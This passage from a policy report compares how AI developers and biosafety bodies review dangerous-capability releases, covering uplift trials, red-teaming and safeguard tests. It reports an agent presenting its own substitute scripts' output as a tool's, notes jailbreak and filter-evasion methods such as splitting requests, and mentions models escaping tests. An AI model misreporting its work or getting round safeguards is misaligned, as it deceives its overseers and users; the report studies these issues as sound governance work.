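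The Trust's strongest power is over the board. When Anthropic set it up, the trustees could elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), confirms that the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. They could use this power to replace directors who tolerated dangerous releases, but it would be a slow way to stop an imminent release.

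In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust more direct powers. The company must brief the trustees regularly and get their approval for its choice of outside reviewers, and the trustees can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. They still cannot veto an ordinary release.

After the planned sale of shares, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors that the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders, with the employees, can overrule the Trust. He also thinks that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds give this view some support. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but when Anthropic announced that the economist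 Ben Bernanke was joining three other trustees, it described their combined experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Such trustees would probably need someone else to check a technical argument about misalignment, so their most useful power over a particular report may be to demand an outside review.

### What outside reviewers can do

In a full external review, Anthropic sends a nearly unredacted Risk Report to at least one outside organisation within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. The executives have already made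 their decision by then, so the reviewers can only influence what happens next. Anthropic wants reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

Anthropic must arrange a full review if the Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the risk. Otherwise, it must arrange one, in public or in private, only when the Trust asks.

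The terms of METR's reviews varied considerably in 2026. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one part of Anthropic's February report. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended larger staff surveys on the use of AI models, with better questions and more detailed answer options. METR based this version on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, which suggests that the two organisations were discussing corrections during the review.

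*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) describes a lighter review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers have less reason to trust favourable reviews if a company can suppress unfavourable ones.

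METR had much more access for its November review of the chapter on automated research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by arguing that the details could show others how to speed up AI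 development too.

None of these reviews covers chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's policy lets it assign chapters to reviewers by expertise, so it could send the biological chapters to biologists and still publish a single report.

### A threshold for a whole company

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects that AI is improving at twice the rate it would without much help from AI. In that case, automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

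Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. The effective scale of their training then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much work does not usually bring twice as much progress.

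Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out an apparent conflict between two Anthropic documents. In an amendment to its prospectus, the company based its announcement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it concluded that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner thinks both can be true, since the first judgment is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

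A review of one model at a time could easily miss a threshold of this kind, because the whole company might be speeding up fast even if each model looked only slightly better at research than the last. Anthropic's rule on compulsory external review depends on whether a *model* has crossed the threshold, so the company could argue that no existing model has and that the duty has not yet begun. However, its summary of plans for this threshold includes external review without that condition. The safer reading is that the next Risk Report needs external review, and the Trust can remove any doubt by asking for it.

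Anthropic also changed the wording of the threshold in July, a week before the cutoff date for models covered in the August report. Under the new wording, steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant for self-reinforcing progress, whereas steady progress may just continue at the same pace. That is reasonable, and the company is open about how hard the idea is to define. But the chief executive and the officer propose such changes and also judge whether the company has met the threshold, with the board's approval as the main check.

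### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind divides review among standing councils. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* gives three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. When tests suggest a model may be near a capability threshold, staff prepare a response plan for one or more of these bodies to review and approve. If the model has reached a threshold, the appropriate body must also accept a safety case before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

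Google DeepMind has said on its website that the Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. This broad remit includes everyday harms such as unfair treatment. The AGI Safety Council works on extreme risks from very powerful AI systems and periodically checks how the company is carrying out the framework. Google has published much less about what the Trust and Compliance Council does in these reviews.

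The two Google DeepMind councils therefore differ more in the severity of the harms they consider than in the kind of hazard. The AGI Safety Council could review dangerous abilities in both biology and cyberattack, and weigh them together. The other council covers ordinary harms, which OpenAI assigns to teams other than its Safety Advisory Group.

The framework links the councils with "and/or", so outsiders can't tell which of them will review a particular model, or what happens if one approves a plan and another objects. Google DeepMind could address the Future of Life Institute's complaint about unclear authority by publishing a rule that assigns each kind of case to a council and gives one of them the final decision.

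### Microsoft and the joint board

For several years, Microsoft's review of the most capable models mainly covered models built by OpenAI. In 2021 the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model above them was supposed to go to the board before its first release or its use in a product. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board reviewed models for safety and alignment in general, and that it had reviewed GPT-4.

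In June 2024 The New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. He said it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that some small tests had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

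OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the breach by accident. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach, which Sam Altman had not mentioned there. The Journal also reported that Altman had told directors the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of them.

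The board's expertise made no difference in India because nobody asked it to approve the test. The people running the test may have thought that a small trial did not count as a deployment. A shared board also makes it easier for each company to assume that the other has asked for approval, though there is no evidence that this happened here. A clearer remit covering any test on members of the public, however small, would help. A technical barrier that kept engineers from connecting an unreleased model to real users without a recorded approval would help more, because a missed review would then stop the test.

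Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 gives the decision to executives. Staff rate a model as low, medium, high or critical risk for three hazards: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. They then send their findings and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or to their delegates. In the recommendation, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft has given little detail on how the Deployment Safety Board fits into this process.

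### Executives and risk owners at Meta, Amazon and xAI

Meta and Amazon both leave the decision to release a model to senior managers. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, research and product teams assess a model for catastrophic risks from cyberattack and chemical or biological weapons. A leadership team can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta does not name the members of this team, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is independent of the people who want to release the model.

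Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, is more precise. If a model crosses one of the company's thresholds, the testers report this to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leaders approve a plan for safeguards, then read an evaluation of how well the safeguards work before making a "go/no-go" decision. The senior vice president has an interest in releasing the model, and the other two provide some balance. But none of the three is likely to be a specialist in biological risks, so for those risks much depends on how clearly the testers explain their results.

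In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI planned to make individual employees, called risk owners, responsible for reducing particular risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. This makes it clear whom to ask when a safeguard fails. But an owner who designs the safeguards against biological misuse and then judges whether they are good enough is checking their own work. xAI did not describe a panel that would compare the owners' findings, or name the person who would decide on a release if the owners disagreed.

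The table compares these arrangements with OpenAI's, using the version of each policy discussed above.

| Developer | Who reviews | Harms covered | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Chief executive or a delegate | The board's safety committee can halt a release |
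| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Staff experts, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Each threshold separately, mainly CBRN weapons and AI research | Chief executive and officer | No set procedure; the board has its ordinary powers |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Staff experts and internal critics, with outside reviewers in some cases | At least four catastrophic dangers, across all public models and some internal ones | Chief executive and officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if comparison with competitors plays a major role | No set procedure; the Trust can replace a majority of the board |
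| Google DeepMind, 2025 | One or more of several councils | Listed severe risks, with a broader remit for the Responsibility and Safety Council | The "appropriate" governance body | Not published |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff assessors, who make a recommendation | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy | Executive officers or their delegates | Not published |
| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, then a leadership team | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | Leadership team | Not published |
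| Amazon, 2025 | Testers, then senior executives | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research | Senior leadership | Not published |
| xAI, 2025 | No panel described; planned owners for particular risks | Misuse, including weapons and cyberattack, and loss of control | Not published | Not published |

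## How a single-hazard review works inside an AI company

No developer described so far has announced a panel that decides only on biological misuse. Specialists in that hazard write the threat model, test the AI model and interpret the results, then give their finding to decision-makers who also deal with other dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about a few decisions on biological and chemical weapons for outsiders to judge how strong such findings are.

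### Threat models and tests

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI staff and outside experts in biosecurity and virology wrote the biological threat model. They set out the stages of an attack and identified the critical steps. A step was critical if failing it would stop or badly delay an attacker, several kinds of attacker would need it, and AI could help a lot with it.

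The experts also found a danger between OpenAI's thresholds for helping novices with known agents and for helping experts with new ones. A model might help experts with known agents, so OpenAI added safeguards against this before the launch.

Anthropic's policy at the time demanded more on paper. Staff had to make a compelling case that they had not left out any threat model with substantial risk. Nobody can fully prove that, but outside experts who are free to disagree with the staff are probably the best check.

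Automated tests usually come next. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests of what a model knows from tests of what it can do, such as finding the fault in a laboratory procedure. Anthropic uses "rule-out" and "rule-in" tests. A model that fails a rule-out test is below the threshold, because a dangerous model should have passed. A rule-in test is hard enough that a pass suggests the model is above the threshold. On one set of long virology tasks, a score below 50 per cent ruled out the danger, a score above 80 per cent suggested it, and a score in between meant that more testing was needed.

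Rule-out tests stop being useful as models improve. Experts averaged 22.1 per cent on one virology test, and by May 2025 even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged to be below its threshold, was beating them. A model with web access may also look up an answer that the testers wanted it to work out. OpenAI counts this as a flaw in the test, though the answer would be just as useful to an attacker.

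In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and see how much the model helps them. They can notice things that a score doesn't show. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that ChatGPT agent had failed to run a biological design tool, written substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's. In other SecureBio tests, the product apparently changed partway through and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3, an older OpenAI model, so someone who saw only those scores might have thought the new model was less capable.

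An uplift study tests the threat model most directly, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. Marshall and colleagues describe these studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Companies mostly use written tasks instead of laboratory work. A randomised trial that did use a laboratory found no significant overall uplift from mid-2025 models. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

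### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran that trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, averaged 42 per cent, an uplift of 1.7 times. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and expected significant additional risk at five times or more. Opus 4 was within the limit, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to it to rule out the danger.

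The small size of the groups supports that caution. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3. Because the control group averaged 25 per cent, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only four times, so the trial could not have reached the upper limit of five on this measure.

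Other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one long virology task, above the rule-in level, and 72 per cent on the other. Deloitte's red-teamers thought it substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the uplift trial, every participant's plan had critical failures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers told the company Opus 4 was different in kind from any model they had tested before.

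Anthropic released Opus 4 under those stronger protections against misuse and theft without determining that the model needed them. It released Sonnet 4 without them. Yet Sonnet 4's scores on the virology tasks, 55 and 63.5 per cent, were in the range that called for more testing, and its uplift result came from an earlier and probably weaker version. Anthropic relied on the red-teamers' view that Sonnet 4 was clearly less dangerous than Opus 4, and on Sonnet 4's smaller gains elsewhere. That judgment was reasonable, but it did not follow from the thresholds alone. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI also questioned whether the tests supported the decision on Opus 4.

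The evidence was also narrower than the threshold, which covered all CBRN weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. Its new filters at first blocked only help with biological weapons.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. The specialists supplied a finding, but it came close to a recommendation because Deloitte's red-teamers had to assess whether releasing the model without the stronger protections would meaningfully increase the risk.

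### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

The agent scored higher than earlier OpenAI models on questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but lower than the median scientist with a doctorate. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. In a separate exercise, experts found that it gave no significant help in designing new threats.

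None of these results was conclusive, so OpenAI looked at the trend. Earlier models had already been just short of the High threshold, and each new one was slightly better, so the company considered the improvements together. OpenAI used almost the same reasoning for GPT-5, and Marshall and colleagues report that it kept the High rating for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

Here a general panel considered the specialists' work. The Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating and later found the safeguards sufficient.

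### Why "cannot rule out" became a ground for acting

The rule came from Anthropic's policy, which treated a model as over a threshold unless staff could show otherwise. Anthropic expected there might be a long period when nobody could either show that a model was close to the threshold or rule out the risk.

Weak models fail the easy tests, which is good evidence that they are safe. Once a model passes, the company needs harder tests, usually with human participants, to learn whether it is dangerous. These take time, and Anthropic released Opus 4 while still evaluating it. If staff think there is a one in five chance that a model is over the threshold and wait for proof before adding safeguards, they accept that chance in the meantime.

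Omitting necessary safeguards could also be much worse than adding unnecessary ones, because it could contribute to an irreversible disaster. Unnecessary safeguards use more computing power and block some legitimate questions, but a company can remove them later. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections, despite the uncertainty. Anthropic also wanted to practise using its protections before it definitely needed them.

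However, both companies responded to doubt by adding safeguards and still put their models on sale. This was practical because the safeguards were nearly ready. If a company had no adequate safeguards for a threshold, the same rule could delay a release for months on doubt alone.

The rule also doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by setting an alert threshold below the main one. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for CBRN but not the main one, and that the company still added precautionary safeguards. A lower threshold gives reviewers a fixed point at which to start acting, but someone still has to decide where to set it.

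### Testing the safeguards

Once a company treats a model as dangerous, its specialists have to find out whether the safeguards work. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's refusals across many questions. In their threat models, an attacker would need help over a long period, perhaps weeks or months, so one leaked answer matters much less than a method that keeps working.

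OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors. One picks out conversations about biology, and the other checks those for dangerous content. The first caught 96 per cent of biology-related material in tests. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous content, and about 65 per cent of what it flagged was dangerous. The 96 and 84 per cent rates can't be multiplied to give the chance of catching an attacker, because OpenAI measured them on different material and an attacker would keep looking for requests that get past both monitors.

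People with relevant expertise therefore attacked the whole system. Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates in fields relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided the content was allowed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had access to information ordinary users would not have, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions. OpenAI patched all seven but acknowledged others might appear after release. FAR.AI, another outside tester, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning.

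OpenAI also ran its own experiment, in which novices answered questions about two known biological agents, once with ordinary resources such as search engines and once with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent on one topic and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). The results suggest that the true effect was smaller, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

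This experiment cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's trial because OpenAI's novices used a version of the product people would get, while Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards. A low score in OpenAI's experiment could mean that the model lacked relevant knowledge or that its safeguards worked. The result is good enough for judging a release, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if someone stole the model and removed the safeguards.

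Specialists also have to check what the safeguards block by mistake. *BioTIER* contains 398 requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer, all written by people with doctorates in relevant fields. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that filters often block legitimate scientific questions and attackers may get past them by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts or spreading it across accounts. Some researchers need answers that the public should not get, so Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its filters, and OpenAI planned a similar programme for biodefence and life sciences. Specialists then have to test the vetting as well.

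OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report, partly to avoid helping attackers. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online commentary on the release, objected that OpenAI had not made clear whether it claimed to meet its own High security standard, and that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim. The Safety Advisory Group saw the full report, so it could ask questions that outsiders could not.

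### Known weapons and new ones

By 2026 Anthropic had separate thresholds in its Risk Reports for two kinds of chemical and biological danger. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training get known weapons, and CB-2 covers new weapons.

According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. In a virology uplift trial described in *Section 2*, from the same set of summaries, participants averaged 27 per cent without AI and 68 per cent with Mythos Preview. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

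The ratio between those scores is about 2.5, almost the same as for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, when Anthropic said only that it could not rule out the danger. The trials differed, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but their similarity suggests that Anthropic based its stronger conclusion in 2026 on the evidence as a whole rather than on a jump in this measure.

In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities. This is a weaker claim than finding that the model could actually help a novice finish a weapon. Anthropic had assessed the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 differently in June, judging that it would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though the company said this was uncertain.

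The finding on new weapons is less certain. Anthropic concluded in June that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds close to the danger the threshold was meant to identify.

A change of wording may explain how both statements could be true. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to cover helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model could help such a team a lot without replacing its best scientists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but if ConductAtlas describes it correctly, Mythos 5 might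 have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

The evidence on CB-2 depends heavily on expert opinion. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's later finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. Most of that evidence came from red-teaming, in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was from May. Human experts are probably better than automated tests at judging whether a plan makes strategic sense, but outsiders cannot easily repeat their assessments, and another group of experts might disagree.

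For CB-2, Anthropic's 2026 policy called for an overall assessment of risk, and the company did not treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that a model had crossed the threshold. Specialists still supplied the finding, and the same two executives still made the decision.

### Cyberattack and GPT-6 Astra

A cyber review follows similar steps, but testers can let the model attempt the harmful act itself on a simulated network. In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent more than 100 published hacking puzzles and two longer exercises, one of them an attack on a small online shop's network. The agent could not complete the shop exercise alone or with a rough plan, but it succeeded when testers supplied part of the solution. OpenAI rated the agent below High for cybersecurity.

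Success in such a test is much closer to real harm than a good written plan for a biological weapon is, so reviewers have to infer less. Testing can also be dangerous, because a capable model may break out of the test, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's ratings rose quickly. The company treated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, according to Marshall and colleagues, and in September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

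Restricted access suits cybersecurity because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A company that vets people well can let defenders find and fix weaknesses before criminals get the same tools. Restricting access addresses misuse by outsiders, but it does little about a model that attacks other systems during training or testing.

OpenAI has not announced a separate panel for cyber risk. Under its 2025 framework, the specialists' findings on Astra would have gone to the Safety Advisory Group, as their findings on biology did. Anthropic's 2025 policy also sent findings to general decision-makers, but gave them less guidance. It set no threshold for cyber risk and promised only continuing assessment, with tests before or after deployment. If Anthropic's specialists had reported a serious danger, no rule would have specified what to do next.

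### Nuclear weapons and classified knowledge

For nuclear and radiological weapons, a developer may not be able to do the specialist work itself. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so ordinary employees cannot write a full threat model or check whether an answer is dangerously accurate. In 2025, Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, had been working with Anthropic since February 2024 and evaluated its models.

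The agency gave Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance, which helped the two develop safeguards together. As a result, the executives who decided on Claude Opus 4 had to take the nuclear finding largely on trust, though they could read a detailed account of the biological uplift trial. If the agency had reported a low risk, the executives could not have checked whether its tests were hard enough or whether it had drawn out the model's full abilities.

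Under this arrangement, Anthropic still decides whether to release a model. It describes the agency as a partner that evaluates models and helps with safeguards, and does not mention any power to stop a release. A developer could employ a few people with security clearances to question the agency's methods. They would understand more of the evidence than their colleagues, but could not fully explain their conclusions to a chief executive who lacked a clearance. Anthropic does not publish the results, so the public cannot tell whether a finding about nuclear risk has ever delayed a model.

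## Biosafety committees and developers of biology-only models

Research institutions had review panels for a single hazard long before AI companies did. Almost 50 years ago, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. Institutions that take NIH money for such research must have a biosafety committee to review it.

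### What a biosafety committee can stop

A biosafety committee assesses whether anything in an experiment could infect laboratory staff or escape the laboratory, and how much containment the experiment needs. Containment runs from level 1, for work with little risk, to level 4, for the most dangerous pathogens. The committee also reviews the rooms, procedures and staff training.

Some experiments need NIH's approval as well as the committee's. Examples in Middle Tennessee State University's (2026) summary of the guidelines include giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, and making genes for a toxin with a lethal dose below 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. The committee must also approve any transfer of engineered genetic material into a human volunteer.

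These rules may soon change. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, would extend review to pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease), whether or not anyone has modified them. It would end review of genetically modified plants. NIH planned to publish a final version in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have done so yet.

Under the draft, a committee needs at least five members with the expertise to assess the institution's research. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, so that they can represent the surrounding community. An institution that works at containment level 3 or 4 must also give its biological safety officer a vote. Members who work on a project or have a financial interest in it can answer the committee's questions but cannot take part in approving it. The current membership rules are probably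 similar, since NIH (2026) compares them with the draft and does not list membership among the main changes.

The committee has more power over an experiment than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has over a release. If a university president let an experiment go ahead without the committee's approval, the university would break a condition of its NIH funding and could lose the money. Under the draft, approval lasts at most three years, and researchers need fresh approval for any change that might affect safety. The public can also see more of the committee's work. The University of Maine (2025) told its researchers that institutions must publish the approved minutes of committee meetings held from June 2025 onwards. The committee isn't fully independent, since the institution appoints its members, but the two outsiders make it harder for the institution to form a committee that simply agrees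 with it.

This power covers only physical work, because the draft applies to research in laboratories with a containment level, and a computer cluster has none. The draft's definition of a "novel agent" includes organisms that scientists create with the help of AI. If a laboratory wants to build such an organism and no containment level exists for it, the committee must ask NIH to set one before approving the work. The committee therefore reviews the plan to build the organism but has no authority over the AI model that designed it.

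### Research that could be misused

Biosafety committees mainly guard against accidents. But a perfectly contained experiment can still reveal how to make a virus spread more easily, and an attacker could use the published result. Scientists call such work dual-use research of concern, and institutions review it separately.

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a new policy on this research, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it vastly expanded the range of agents and experiments needing review and placed substantial new burdens on institutions. The policy was milder on computer models. According to Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, the science office recommended oversight of models that could enable the design of new biological agents or more dangerous pandemic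 pathogens.

The 2024 policy had little chance to work. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement, and NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous.

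The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. If a project only has the potential to do this, it can still get funding after several steps:

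1. The lead researcher declares in writing that the project may fall under the policy.
2. The researcher and an institutional review entity, a panel of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If a funding agency is interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation to the agency, which decides.

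If funded work later looks as if it may meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The institutional panel in this process has a weaker position than a biosafety committee. It helps the researcher write the assessment, so it partly judges its own work, and it does not make the final recommendation. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up these panels. Baer, a lawyer, warns in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) that an existing committee may not qualify.

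The new policy also narrows oversight of computer models. It applies when someone plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work. It does not prohibit the computational work itself, even the design of new agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of security concerns is involved. The White House science office will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are developing together.

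Suppose a university team uses federal money to train a model on the genomes of viruses that infect people, and plans to put the model online. The biosafety committee has no role because there is no laboratory work. The new review entity probably has none either, because the policy defines dangerous research as research *with a biological agent*, and the team has only data. The team could apparently publish the model without approval from either. If it then wanted to make a virus the model had designed, it might need approval from both the committee and a federal agency.

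### What the developers of three models did

The developers of ESM3, Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3, which are among the best-known biology-only models, took different precautions. ESM3 can generate new proteins, Evo 2 can generate new DNA sequences, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules.

EvolutionaryScale trained a version of ESM3 without sequences resembling potentially concerning viral proteins and compared it with a version trained on them, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). The company used both versions to predict how mutations would affect viral proteins, then checked the predictions against laboratory experiments that had measured the effects of many mutations. The version without the viral data did worse on viral proteins, but removing the data did not unduly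 harm its performance on other proteins.

This test was sensible and took little extra work, because the developers could reuse an existing benchmark of such models' performance. The Center points out that a separate test of danger may often be unnecessary in biology. A model that predicts which virus variants will escape a vaccine helps vaccine designers and attackers for the same reason, so one score measures both its usefulness and its danger. However, this kind of test only measures a model as released, and users can train an open model further.

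The developers of Evo 2 trained it on about nine trillion DNA bases and left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 harmful human viruses. The altered model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the virus behind COVID-19 that could evade immunity. That is far short of designing a working pathogen, and the researchers were skilled. Still, the experiment is good evidence that removing data does not protect an open model from someone who has that data and can train models.

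Google DeepMind relied more on outside advice and limits on access. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it said it had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry about the risks. At first, outside researchers could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work. Six months later, the company published the code and let academics apply for the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Requiring applications lets a developer refuse suspicious applicants, but it depends on approved users not sharing the weights.

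There seems to be no public evidence that a standing panel reviewed any of these three models before release. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council could plausibly have done so, since its remit includes research projects, but it is unclear whether the council considered AlphaFold 3. Consulting 50 experts may produce better advice than a committee of five would, but without a panel, outsiders cannot tell who weighed the experts' opinions, whether any experts objected, or who could have stopped the release.

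Outside testing was also rare. Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no third party had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Many developers had voluntarily promised to check their systems themselves for meaningful safety and security concerns before release. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) reports that this set of commitments had 186 signatories by April 2025.

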